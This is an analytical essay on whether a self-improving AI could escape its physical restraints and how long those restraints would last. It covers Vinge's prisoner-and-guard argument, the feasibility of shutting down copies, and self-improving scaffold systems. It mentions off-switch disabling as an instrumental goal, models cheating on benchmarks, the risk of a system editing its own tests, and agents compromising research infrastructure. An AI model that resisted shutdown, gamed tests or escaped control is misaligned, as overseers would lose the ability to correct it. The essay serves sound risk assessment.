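# Could a self-improving AI escape its physical restraints, and how long would those restraints last?

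## The argument and what has to be judged

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program that runs only on machines with electricity. People generate that electricity, cool and repair the machines, and make the spare parts. A physical restraint is any limit on an AI system that comes from this dependence. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. Physical restraints matter to the debate about loss of control because an AI system cannot remove them by editing code, as it might remove a limit set by another program.

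According to an argument with roots in the 1950s, physical restraints would hold a self-improving AI only temporarily. Through recursive self-improvement, the AI would build a better version of itself, which would then build a still better one, until the restraints failed. People on both sides of the dispute tend to leave out how long that would take. The length of time matters because people could use ten years to pass laws and develop better safeguards, but could do very little in an afternoon.

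### What an AI system is made of

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are right. The weights determine how the model behaves, and they are stored in a file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, takes much heavier equipment. A server loads the weights into the memory of specialized chips, which perform an enormous number of multiplications for every word or word fragment the model produces. Companies house these chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings with a large power supply, a cooling plant and fast network links.

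The scaffold is the ordinary program code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, because the same model can answer single questions or run in a continuing loop of planning and action, depending on the scaffold.

The system's weights and scaffold are files that someone with access can copy or edit, but running them depends on chips, cables and pumps that someone has to build, carry and mend. This dependence creates three physical restraints. The system may be tied to one site, because few other places have machines that could run it. It needs electricity, and stops when the supply stops. It also needs upkeep, which is the repair, cooling, fuelling and replacement work that keeps computing hardware running. Without upkeep, the machines fail gradually.

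### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is short:

1. The system is software.
2. Whoever has access to software can change it and copy it.
3. A system that improves itself will find ways round fixed obstacles.
4. Therefore restraints that rest on hardware buy time and no more.

Nobody disputes that the system is software, though this description leaves out the hardware it runs on. A copy of the software would work exactly like the original on a powerful enough machine. These are both facts about the world, but whether the system could copy itself or make itself more capable is a question of capability.

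Most of the weight rests on the line about obstacles, which packs three claims into one sentence:

- A claim about capability: the system gets better at whatever the obstacle demands, and that may be persuasion or robotics as well as programming.
- A claim about motive: the system has a reason to get past the obstacle.
- A claim about the world: a way past exists, and people do not strengthen the obstacle in the meantime.

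*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) gives a version of the usual argument for the motive claim. A machine with the goal of fetching coffee acquires a further goal of disabling its off-switch, since it cannot fetch anything once someone has turned it off. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, objects in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that this is "a vague conceptual argument" rather than proof, and that real models do not pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly. He still counts dangerous motives as a real risk, because training can go wrong in many stranger ways.

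The conclusion needs all three claims together. Someone who gave each a 70 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the combination at 34 percent. They are not really independent, since a more capable system would also find more openings in the world, so that person's figure ought to be somewhat higher. The numbers are invented, but the structure is real: strong evidence on capability does nothing to raise a low estimate of motive. (A person can supply the missing motive, of course, by copying the system somewhere on purpose.)

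The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, sorts loss-of-control risk the same way, into what a system can do, what it tends to do, and the environment in which people deploy it. Its environment category covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has to the outside, and what actions it may take. A model with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that an equally clever customer-service chatbot lacks.

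The published reviews of the evidence are less reassuring than their headline findings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes growing evidence of capabilities that could undermine human control, but says these are not yet sufficient for a loss of control. It cites the International AI Safety Report for that judgment, so the two documents amount to one opinion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored the available tests on how well they measure what they set out to measure, and found only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios so far. It attributes this result to immature tests and warns against reading it as a finding of low risk.

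### Turing, Good and Vinge

In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic ...". Even then, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Gonçalves, 2023, *Irony with a Point*). According to Jones (2004), *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, no sound recording survives, but the BBC's transcript and Turing's own script do.

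Turing mentions the switch in a clause that begins "Even if we could". He assumed for the sake of argument that it would work, without saying whether he thought it would, and went on to what interested him, the humiliation. In another talk from about the same year, he said he expected the machines "to take control" at some stage, because they would soon outstrip human thinking, could sharpen their wits on one another, and would not die. Gonçalves reads both talks as satire on intellectuals who feared for their position, by a man who nonetheless believed such machines were possible. On that reading, neither passage is an engineering forecast.

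The remark about dying leaves out maintenance, and it fit poorly with the equipment of the time. In the same radio series, the engineer Freddie Williams described a computer memory that corrupted its contents unless a circuit kept rewriting them.

The series also included an early disagreement about programs that change themselves. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist, explained that recent machines held instructions and numbers in the same store, so a program could alter its own instructions as it ran. He insisted that the machine did this "literally and blindly", following what the programmer had already worked out. The mathematician Max Newman was less sure, pointing out three days later that a program of moderate length could lead to operations so complex that its own composer could not predict them. Turing also disagreed with Hartree, arguing that people may give a machine orders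 without knowing what will result. Newman and Turing had the stronger argument, though unpredictability alone does not make a program more capable.

The statistician I. J. Good took the step from self-change to runaway improvement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people need make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition leaves open the question of the machine's motives. Good (1962) had already considered that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested that people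 could overcome this by letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

Good's intelligence explosion involved hardware as well as software. In his 1965 text, the machine improves itself "by acquiring new equipment", and he repeatedly worries about how much the machine would cost. Good expected computer components to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but he did not infer a mind a million times faster. Because the brain has billions of neurons working at once, he thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too, with a vast number of elements running side by side, and someone would have to supply those elements.

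Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" (Vinge, 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by surrounding them with rules or physical barriers. Vinge objected to rules on economic grounds. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly inferior to its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would favor the rivals. He used a thought experiment to argue against physical barriers.

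### The prisoner and the guard

Vinge imagined a person shut in a house with only a narrow data link to their captors, who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

If the prisoner thinks *s* times as fast as the guard, then *t* hours for the guard are *s* × *t* hours for the prisoner. If *s* is one million, one hour for the guard is a million hours for the prisoner, or about 114 years at 8,766 hours per year. The prisoner gets a year of thinking time every 32 seconds, and about 900 years in an eight-hour shift. Vinge guessed that a merely fast mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at this rate three weeks give the prisoner more than 57,000 years.

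The argument depends on the assumptions that the prisoner wants to leave, that thought alone is enough to find a way out, with no experiments and little new information, and that the guard reads the advice and acts on it without growing suspicious. The last two are in tension because every exchange happens at the guard's pace. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the guard, a reply that takes the guard a minute feels to the prisoner like a wait of almost two years. That speed gives the prisoner far longer to prepare each message, but it does not let the guard answer more messages in a day.

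The house in Vinge's story also has working lights and plumbing, so the story covers confinement to one site but not the need for electricity and upkeep. Fast thinking helps less with those. If a replacement pump takes a week to arrive, it takes a week however fast the prisoner thinks, though a fast mind might plan for the failure or persuade someone to order the pump early.

Developers today instead load the same weights onto many servers and run many copies in parallel, each modestly faster than a person. Amodei, who thought "powerful AI" might be one or two years away, describes it as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the response time of the physical world may limit them. The table compares those speeds with Vinge's over one hour of the guard's time. Its last two rows assume one million copies.

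| Who is thinking | Longest single line of thought | Total thinking done |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge's prisoner, at 1,000,000 times human speed | 114 years | 114 years |
| One copy at 10 times | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| One copy at 100 times | about 4 days | about 4 days |
| A million copies at 10 times | 10 hours | about 1,140 years |
| A million copies at 100 times | about 4 days | about 11,400 years |

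The million copies together do at least ten times as much thinking as the prisoner, but no single copy comes close. A copy running at 100 times human speed would need about fourteen months to do 114 years of continuous thought, and one running at 10 times human speed would need more than eleven years. Whether the total thinking or the thinking one copy can do matters more depends on the task. A search through many candidate ideas divides well among copies, but a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last does not. Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems built on a shared model can make correlated errors, so a million copies are not equivalent to a million independent minds.

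So a guard facing such a system has more time than Vinge allowed, at least against any one copy. But the system's access may be harder to monitor, because people now give AI systems internet connections, software tools and conversations with many users at once, whereas Vinge's prisoner had one narrow link to the outside. Vinge's conclusion could still hold without the millionfold speed, but the argument for it would have to rest on the number of copies and the breadth of their access.

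### The cut cable

Many people find all this beside the point. A machine cannot defy physics, they reply, and if someone cuts the cable it stops.

This is true of machines, and it applies to more than the cable. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a study of what a region needs to run its own AI, describes energy, carbon and water as hard limits that better software and hardware cannot fully offset. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of the improvement loop, expresses the limit as *C*<sub>req</sub> ≤ *C*<sub>phys</sub>, meaning that a capability is usable only while the computing capacity it requires does not exceed what the available infrastructure supports. Power, cooling and buildings expand only as fast as construction allows, so software could come to need more computing capacity than its owners can deploy.

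Switching off an AI also works in ordinary conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki call it a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure, provided that people notice the danger in time, can trace it to machines within reach, and can stop those machines without causing something worse. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly describes shutting down AI that remains inside data centers as relatively straightforward technically, but considers it unclear whether a system that has spread widely across personal computers could be shut down at all.

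Cutting the power would certainly stop a particular machine, but this is compatible with the argument for escape, which is that a copy of the program might by then be running on a different one. The program physically needs some machine to run on, but it need not be a particular machine or one controlled by a particular person.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought at the opposite extreme, which holds that people could never regain control if they activated a superintelligence before solving alignment (the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend). That position requires every premise to be fully true, including the claim that the machines could keep running without human consent. Amodei addresses part of this when he considers the objection that AI has no body. He answers that AI systems could take over existing robotic equipment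 such as self-driving cars, or build their own robots, and that plenty of people already act for someone they have never met. This makes it plausible that AI could act in the physical world, but hijacked cars could not keep a data center in repair for years, which is a more demanding job.

### The questions for an assessor

Someone deciding how much protection the restraints give can break the premises into eight questions. Their order matters because each answer narrows the questions after it.

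1. What can the system change in itself: its scaffold, its weights, or only the design of a successor?
2. Can it keep improving while its stock of chips stays the same, or does progress stall until someone builds more?
3. Would it have a reason to rebuild itself or to leave?
4. Is it tied to one site, or are there other machines that could run it?
5. If people decided to switch it off, could they find every copy and act in time?
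6. If people stopped looking after the machines, how long would the machines go on running?
7. When could robots do that work instead, and would that be before the hardware failed?
8. Would people actually withhold power and repair, given what they would lose by it and what the system might offer them?

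## Establishing what the system can change in itself

An AI system that "rewrites its own code" might be doing any of four things: editing its scaffold, speeding up the code that runs the model, retraining the model's weights, or designing a successor. These changes require very different amounts of hardware. A system can edit its scaffold on a laptop, as long as the model is running somewhere, but training a successor at the frontier occupies a data center for weeks or months. Whether a physical restraint would prevent a system from improving itself therefore depends partly on which kind of change it is trying to make.

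### Four kinds of change

| Change | What differs afterwards | Access it takes | Hardware it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the scaffold | Tools, memory, instructions and the order of work | Permission to write to ordinary program files | An ordinary computer, plus any machine that serves the model |
| Speeding up the running code | Speed and cost, with the answers essentially the same | The code that loads and runs the model | Chips of the kind the model runs on, to time each version |
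| Retraining the weights | The model's behavior under any scaffold | The weights file, training code and suitable data | Up to several times the memory that inference takes |
| Designing a successor | There is a new model | All of the above, and control of a large training run | A large cluster of chips for a long time |

Editing a scaffold is ordinary programming. If the scaffold tells the model to test its work once, the system can change "once" to "three times", and anyone can read the edit and undo it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model, which last longer. A system can edit its scaffold even if its operator rents the model over the internet and the weights file is stored on another company's machines.

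The code that runs the model is also an ordinary program. If a system makes it twice as fast, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's own work, reports a test of a related skill, speeding up training code. Each new model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run faster while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

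Weights are harder to change than program code because nobody wrote them, and a reader can't point to the part that produces a given habit. Each weight slightly affects many outputs, and each output depends on many weights. Researchers can sometimes make a narrow edit, such as altering one stored fact, but neither a person nor an AI system can read through the weights and pick out which ones to change to make the model a better planner.

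Training gets round this by measurement. The training program runs the model on examples, computes the error *L*, and works out for each weight *w* whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this with fresh examples many thousands of times. An AI system with the files, data and chips could start the process itself, but it could not skip it by typing in better numbers.

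Retraining also takes more memory than inference. A model with 35 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 70 gigabytes, which just fits on one 80-gigabyte H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A common method of retraining all the weights needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it also stores the corrections and their running averages. That comes to 560 gigabytes, or seven H100s, before any allowance for working memory. Other methods leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on, which takes not much more memory than inference. A machine too small for full retraining may therefore still have enough memory to change the model's behavior.

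Designing a successor means choosing a new architecture, data and training method, then training from scratch. The design may be a modest amount of code, but the successor doesn't exist until the training run has finished, and somebody has to allocate the chips for that run. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the fully autonomous version of this work.

### From proof to trial and error

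In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified and tested its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. EURISKO could not reliably distinguish good changes from bad ones on its own.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest possible test. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that may rewrite any part of its code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also starts with a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its utility. A typical utility is the expected sum of all future rewards,

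*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

from the present step *t* to the end of the machine's life at *T*. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs that switching now gives a higher *u* than leaving the code alone. When a proof succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the proof has to establish that waiting for a better rewrite would not pay. For this reason Schmidhuber calls the accepted changes globally optimal.

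The guarantee covers only changes the machine can prove are improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so a Gödel machine must miss some improvements. One with limited time and memory must miss many more. The design also takes the hardware as given. Its axioms describe how the machine moves from one state to the next, and its rewrites change only the software.

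Schmidhuber thought the limits on proof should not worry anyone, because where no proof of a rewrite's value exists, "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong about engineering, where people routinely adopt useful changes because they tried them and they worked. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that even a simple question, such as whether a new testing tool will help a coding agent, depends on how the underlying model was trained, and nobody can settle it by proof in practice. Their system rewrites itself, as Schmidhuber proposed, but tests changes instead of proving their value.

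The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one coding agent, a scaffold with two simple tools around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and builds up an archive of variants. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
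4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. Those that show basic competence attempt 50 more, and the most promising go on to 200 in total.
5. The child joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports in open-source software. The original agent solved 20.0 percent. The useful changes were practical, such as viewing specific lines of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best.

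When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the editing instead of the improved agents, the gains soon tapered off. This supports the claim that better coding agents are also better at improving coding agents. When they dropped the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad edit handicapped every later version. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, so a search that kept only the top scorer would have discarded them.

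The model's weights stayed frozen, and the machine's agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work because of the computing it would take.

In August 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues went much further in *Mendel Gödel Machine* by changing only the scaffold of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) with 35 billion weights. The model's score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 50.8 to 93.3 percent, above that of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The search took about 40 hours on eight H100s, or about 320 chip-hours, which would cost about $800 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

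Their method changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. In earlier systems, an agent studied one failed attempt at one task. A Mendel agent may also compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. A simplified model shows why comparison helps. Treat the scaffold as *L* parts, of which *d* are faulty, and suppose each task needs *k* parts to work at once. The chance of solving a task is then

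((*L* − *d*) / *L*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a system has 100 parts, 10 of them faulty, and that each task needs 10 working parts. The chance that a task succeeds is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 percent. Repairing eight of the faulty parts raises it to 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 82 percent. A few repairs can therefore more than double a score without changing the model.

Comparison makes those repairs easier to find. If a task with ten parts fails, any of the ten could be at fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only three parts with the first, the fault must be in one of those three, so a guess is right one time in three instead of one in ten. The experiments fit this account, since the search reached only 79.7 percent without the comparison between tasks and 74.6 percent without the comparison between agents. But Liu and colleagues had the budget for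 few repeat runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### How much AI builds AI inside companies

The Gödel machines are research projects with narrow permissions. The AI companies are the place to look for systems that help retrain models and design their successors. The main evidence about these systems is the companies' own figures, which need careful reading.

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic adds that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

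The percentage also depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's 80 percent figure covers lines merged into production, while the 90 percent or more that its leaders have publicly cited includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier 90 percent claim, made after Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing that much within three to six months.

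*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a machine-written item on the Chinese finance site 金融界, gives newer figures from Anthropic's amended filing with the US securities regulator. It reports that Claude wrote over 90 percent of code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer's daily code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The reported jump from eightfold to 45-fold in one quarter does not show that research sped up as much, because lines of code don't measure progress. In its August 2026 risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast.

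Both can be true because writing code is only part of research. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *k*, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

Speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole only to the extent that the other parts allow, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding makes up half the work, an eightfold speedup in coding makes the whole 1.78 times as fast, and a 45-fold speedup makes it 1.96 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Anthropic says it has already seen this effect, because human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

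Staff surveys do not settle the question either. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, but Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely, and an assessor who waits for full automation could miss most of that change.

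In its formal assessments, Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5.1 "well below" its human researchers and engineers, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff. Yet in September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). These statements are compatible if "leads" means carrying out a project whose goal a person has chosen.

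OpenAI has published similar kinds of figures. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, in which an agent may produce far more or far less than a person would.

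According to the same account, people still set priorities and decided what to scale up, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also names computing capacity as a limit that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Whether software gains can keep compounding without new chips is a separate question.

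### Choosing which experiments to run

If people mainly supply judgment, we should measure how good AI judgment has become. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested one part of it, the ability to decide what experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. The study used eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposed experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, carried them out. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single H100 GPU. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

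The efficiency score is the number of chip-hours the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the number the model needed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 chip-hours to match a result that took the best expert 40. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. Leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average model run cost $282, and an expert's cost $9,123.

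The rapid trend is in how quickly models reach a result. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. TasteVal also does not test the ability to choose a problem, which research requires.

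None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most of the better ones combined known methods. This is limited evidence that the models can't invent, because the human experts invented nothing either, and 72 percent of their submissions were also combinations. Forty hours on one chip may be a poor setting for invention. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental. If so, a system could help build a much better successor without an original idea.

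Claude Fable 5.1's weakness in handling evidence may matter more in practice. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A self-improving system with that habit would adopt some changes that do nothing.

Anthropic's own test of research judgment shows that a comparison can easily overstate a model's ability. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and had models propose the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the human's choice 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

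### How the judgment goes wrong

A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, raised the Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 77.9 percent. The same scaffold then scored 13.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with larger codebases, where the original scaffold had scored 16.7 percent. The drop is probably only a very small number of tasks, so it doesn't show that the new scaffold made the model worse, but the 27-point gain did not carry over. The Mendel scaffold did improve the score on SWE-bench Pro, to 26.7 percent, but this 10-point gain was much smaller than its 42-point gain on Polyglot.

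The same thing happens in safety research. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 percent, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

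Chance can also make a scaffold look better than the original when it isn't. Suppose a search generates 24 scaffolds, all exactly as good as the original, and each has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 60 tasks. Their scores will vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and the best of the 24 will typically score about 63 percent, an apparent gain of 13 points that is due entirely to chance.

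The remedy is to score the winner again on tasks that played no part in the search. Darzi, Balija and He (2026) did this in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* and found modest gains. On Polyglot, the best scaffolds raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 57.4 to 65.2 percent and GPT-4o from 22.0 to 28.4 percent. But the Mendel gain is far too large to be luck. With another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in place of Qwen, the Mendel scaffold solved all but seven of the 225 Polyglot tasks (96.9 percent). The search had used only 60 of those tasks, so the scaffold must have solved at least 158 of the other 165. The two studies used different models, searches and starting scaffolds, and a poor starting scaffold leaves more to gain.

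A system may also raise its score by breaking the rules, and a search that keeps whatever scores well will keep a cheat as readily as a real improvement. In TasteVal, an AI auditor checked every run and the researchers confirmed its findings by hand. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. No current frontier model had its official submission flagged, but Jaffe and Sherburn credit this partly to prompts and tasks designed to discourage cheating, so models might cheat more in a looser setup. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a more basic protection, which is that its agents cannot alter the rules of selection. A rising score would not be evidence of improvement if a system could edit the test that decides which of its changes survive.

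The last common mistake is to confuse a better scaffold with a better model. Zhang and colleagues ran their original and evolved scaffolds with models that had taken no part in the search. The evolved scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 23.0 to 33.0 percent with OpenAI's o3-mini, and from 19.0 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The size of the improvement depended on the model, but the improvement was in the scaffold, and restoring the old files would have undone it.

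A system that solves far more tasks with a better scaffold is more capable for practical purposes, though some people dismiss such gains because the weights never changed. A scaffold is also easy to move because its files are small and need no special chips. The Mendel results suggest that someone could develop one cheaply on a small model and then attach it to a stronger one.

### What to record

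For each system, an assessor should write down:

- **The kind of change.** Say whether the system has edited its scaffold, its running code, its weights or a successor's design, and whether it did so in practice or only could. A checksum of the weights file, which is a short code computed from the contents, will reveal whether the weights changed.
- **Actual access.** List the files and machines the system can reach, and test the list. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so permissions on paper are not enough.
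- **Control of the test.** Note who chose the tasks, and whether the system can see the answers or alter the scoring.
- **Scores with the parts swapped.** Run the old and new scaffolds with the same weights, then the new scaffold with a different model, on tasks that played no part in the search. Repeat the runs to find out how much the scores vary by chance.
- **Hardware.** Record the type and number of chips and the hours of use, separately for making the change and for running the improved system.
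- **Human contribution.** Count the interventions, and note who chose the goal, reviewed the result and allotted the chips.
- **Date and model version.** With efficiency at choosing experiments doubling every three months, an assessment from last spring may describe a much weaker system.

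## Working out whether it can keep improving on fixed hardware

Someone could try to slow a self-improving AI by stopping it from getting more chips. Whether this would work depends on software-only improvement, meaning gains in capability from better algorithms, data and code on the same chips. If improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, progress will slow on its own. Otherwise, it could accelerate even without new chips.

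### How doublings speed up or slow down

Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for the research organization Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, starts with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. After two papers, it has learned to run on half the computing power, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 3 papers and the one after that takes 4.5, two researchers finish the first in 1.5 months and four finish the second in about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates. If the doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers instead, they last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only when each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

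The general version uses two quantities. *S* is the level of the software, measured by how much research the AI can do on the fixed stock of chips. *E* is all the research effort so far. The model assumes that

*S* ∝ *E*<sup>*r*</sup>,

so *r* is the number of times the software doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. It also assumes that AI does all the research, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to *S*. The time for each doubling follows in four steps:

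1. To double *S*, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much effort as the one before.
3. The software is twice as good by then, so effort accumulates twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

This ratio is about 0.89 when *r* = 1.2, so progress speeds up, and about 1.35 when *r* = 0.7, so progress slows down. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of one month.

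| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 months | about 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

*r* can't stay at 1.2, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much, and *r* must fall toward zero as the software approaches that limit. If it did stay at 1.2, there would be infinitely many doublings in a little over nine months. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Eth and Davidson think it is probably far above human level, partly because training a leading AI system already takes much more computation than they estimate a human brain performs while growing up.

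Software can still improve quickly when *r* is below 1, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson work out a case with *r* = 0.9 in which the first doubling takes three days. The software doubles about 30 times in the first year, which they put at roughly five years of progress at the 2025 rate. An assessor therefore needs to estimate the starting speed as well as *r*.

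### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson's main evidence is the research group Epoch AI's analysis of image-recognition systems. The training efficiency of these systems doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field, and its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, and at the top it takes a third less time.

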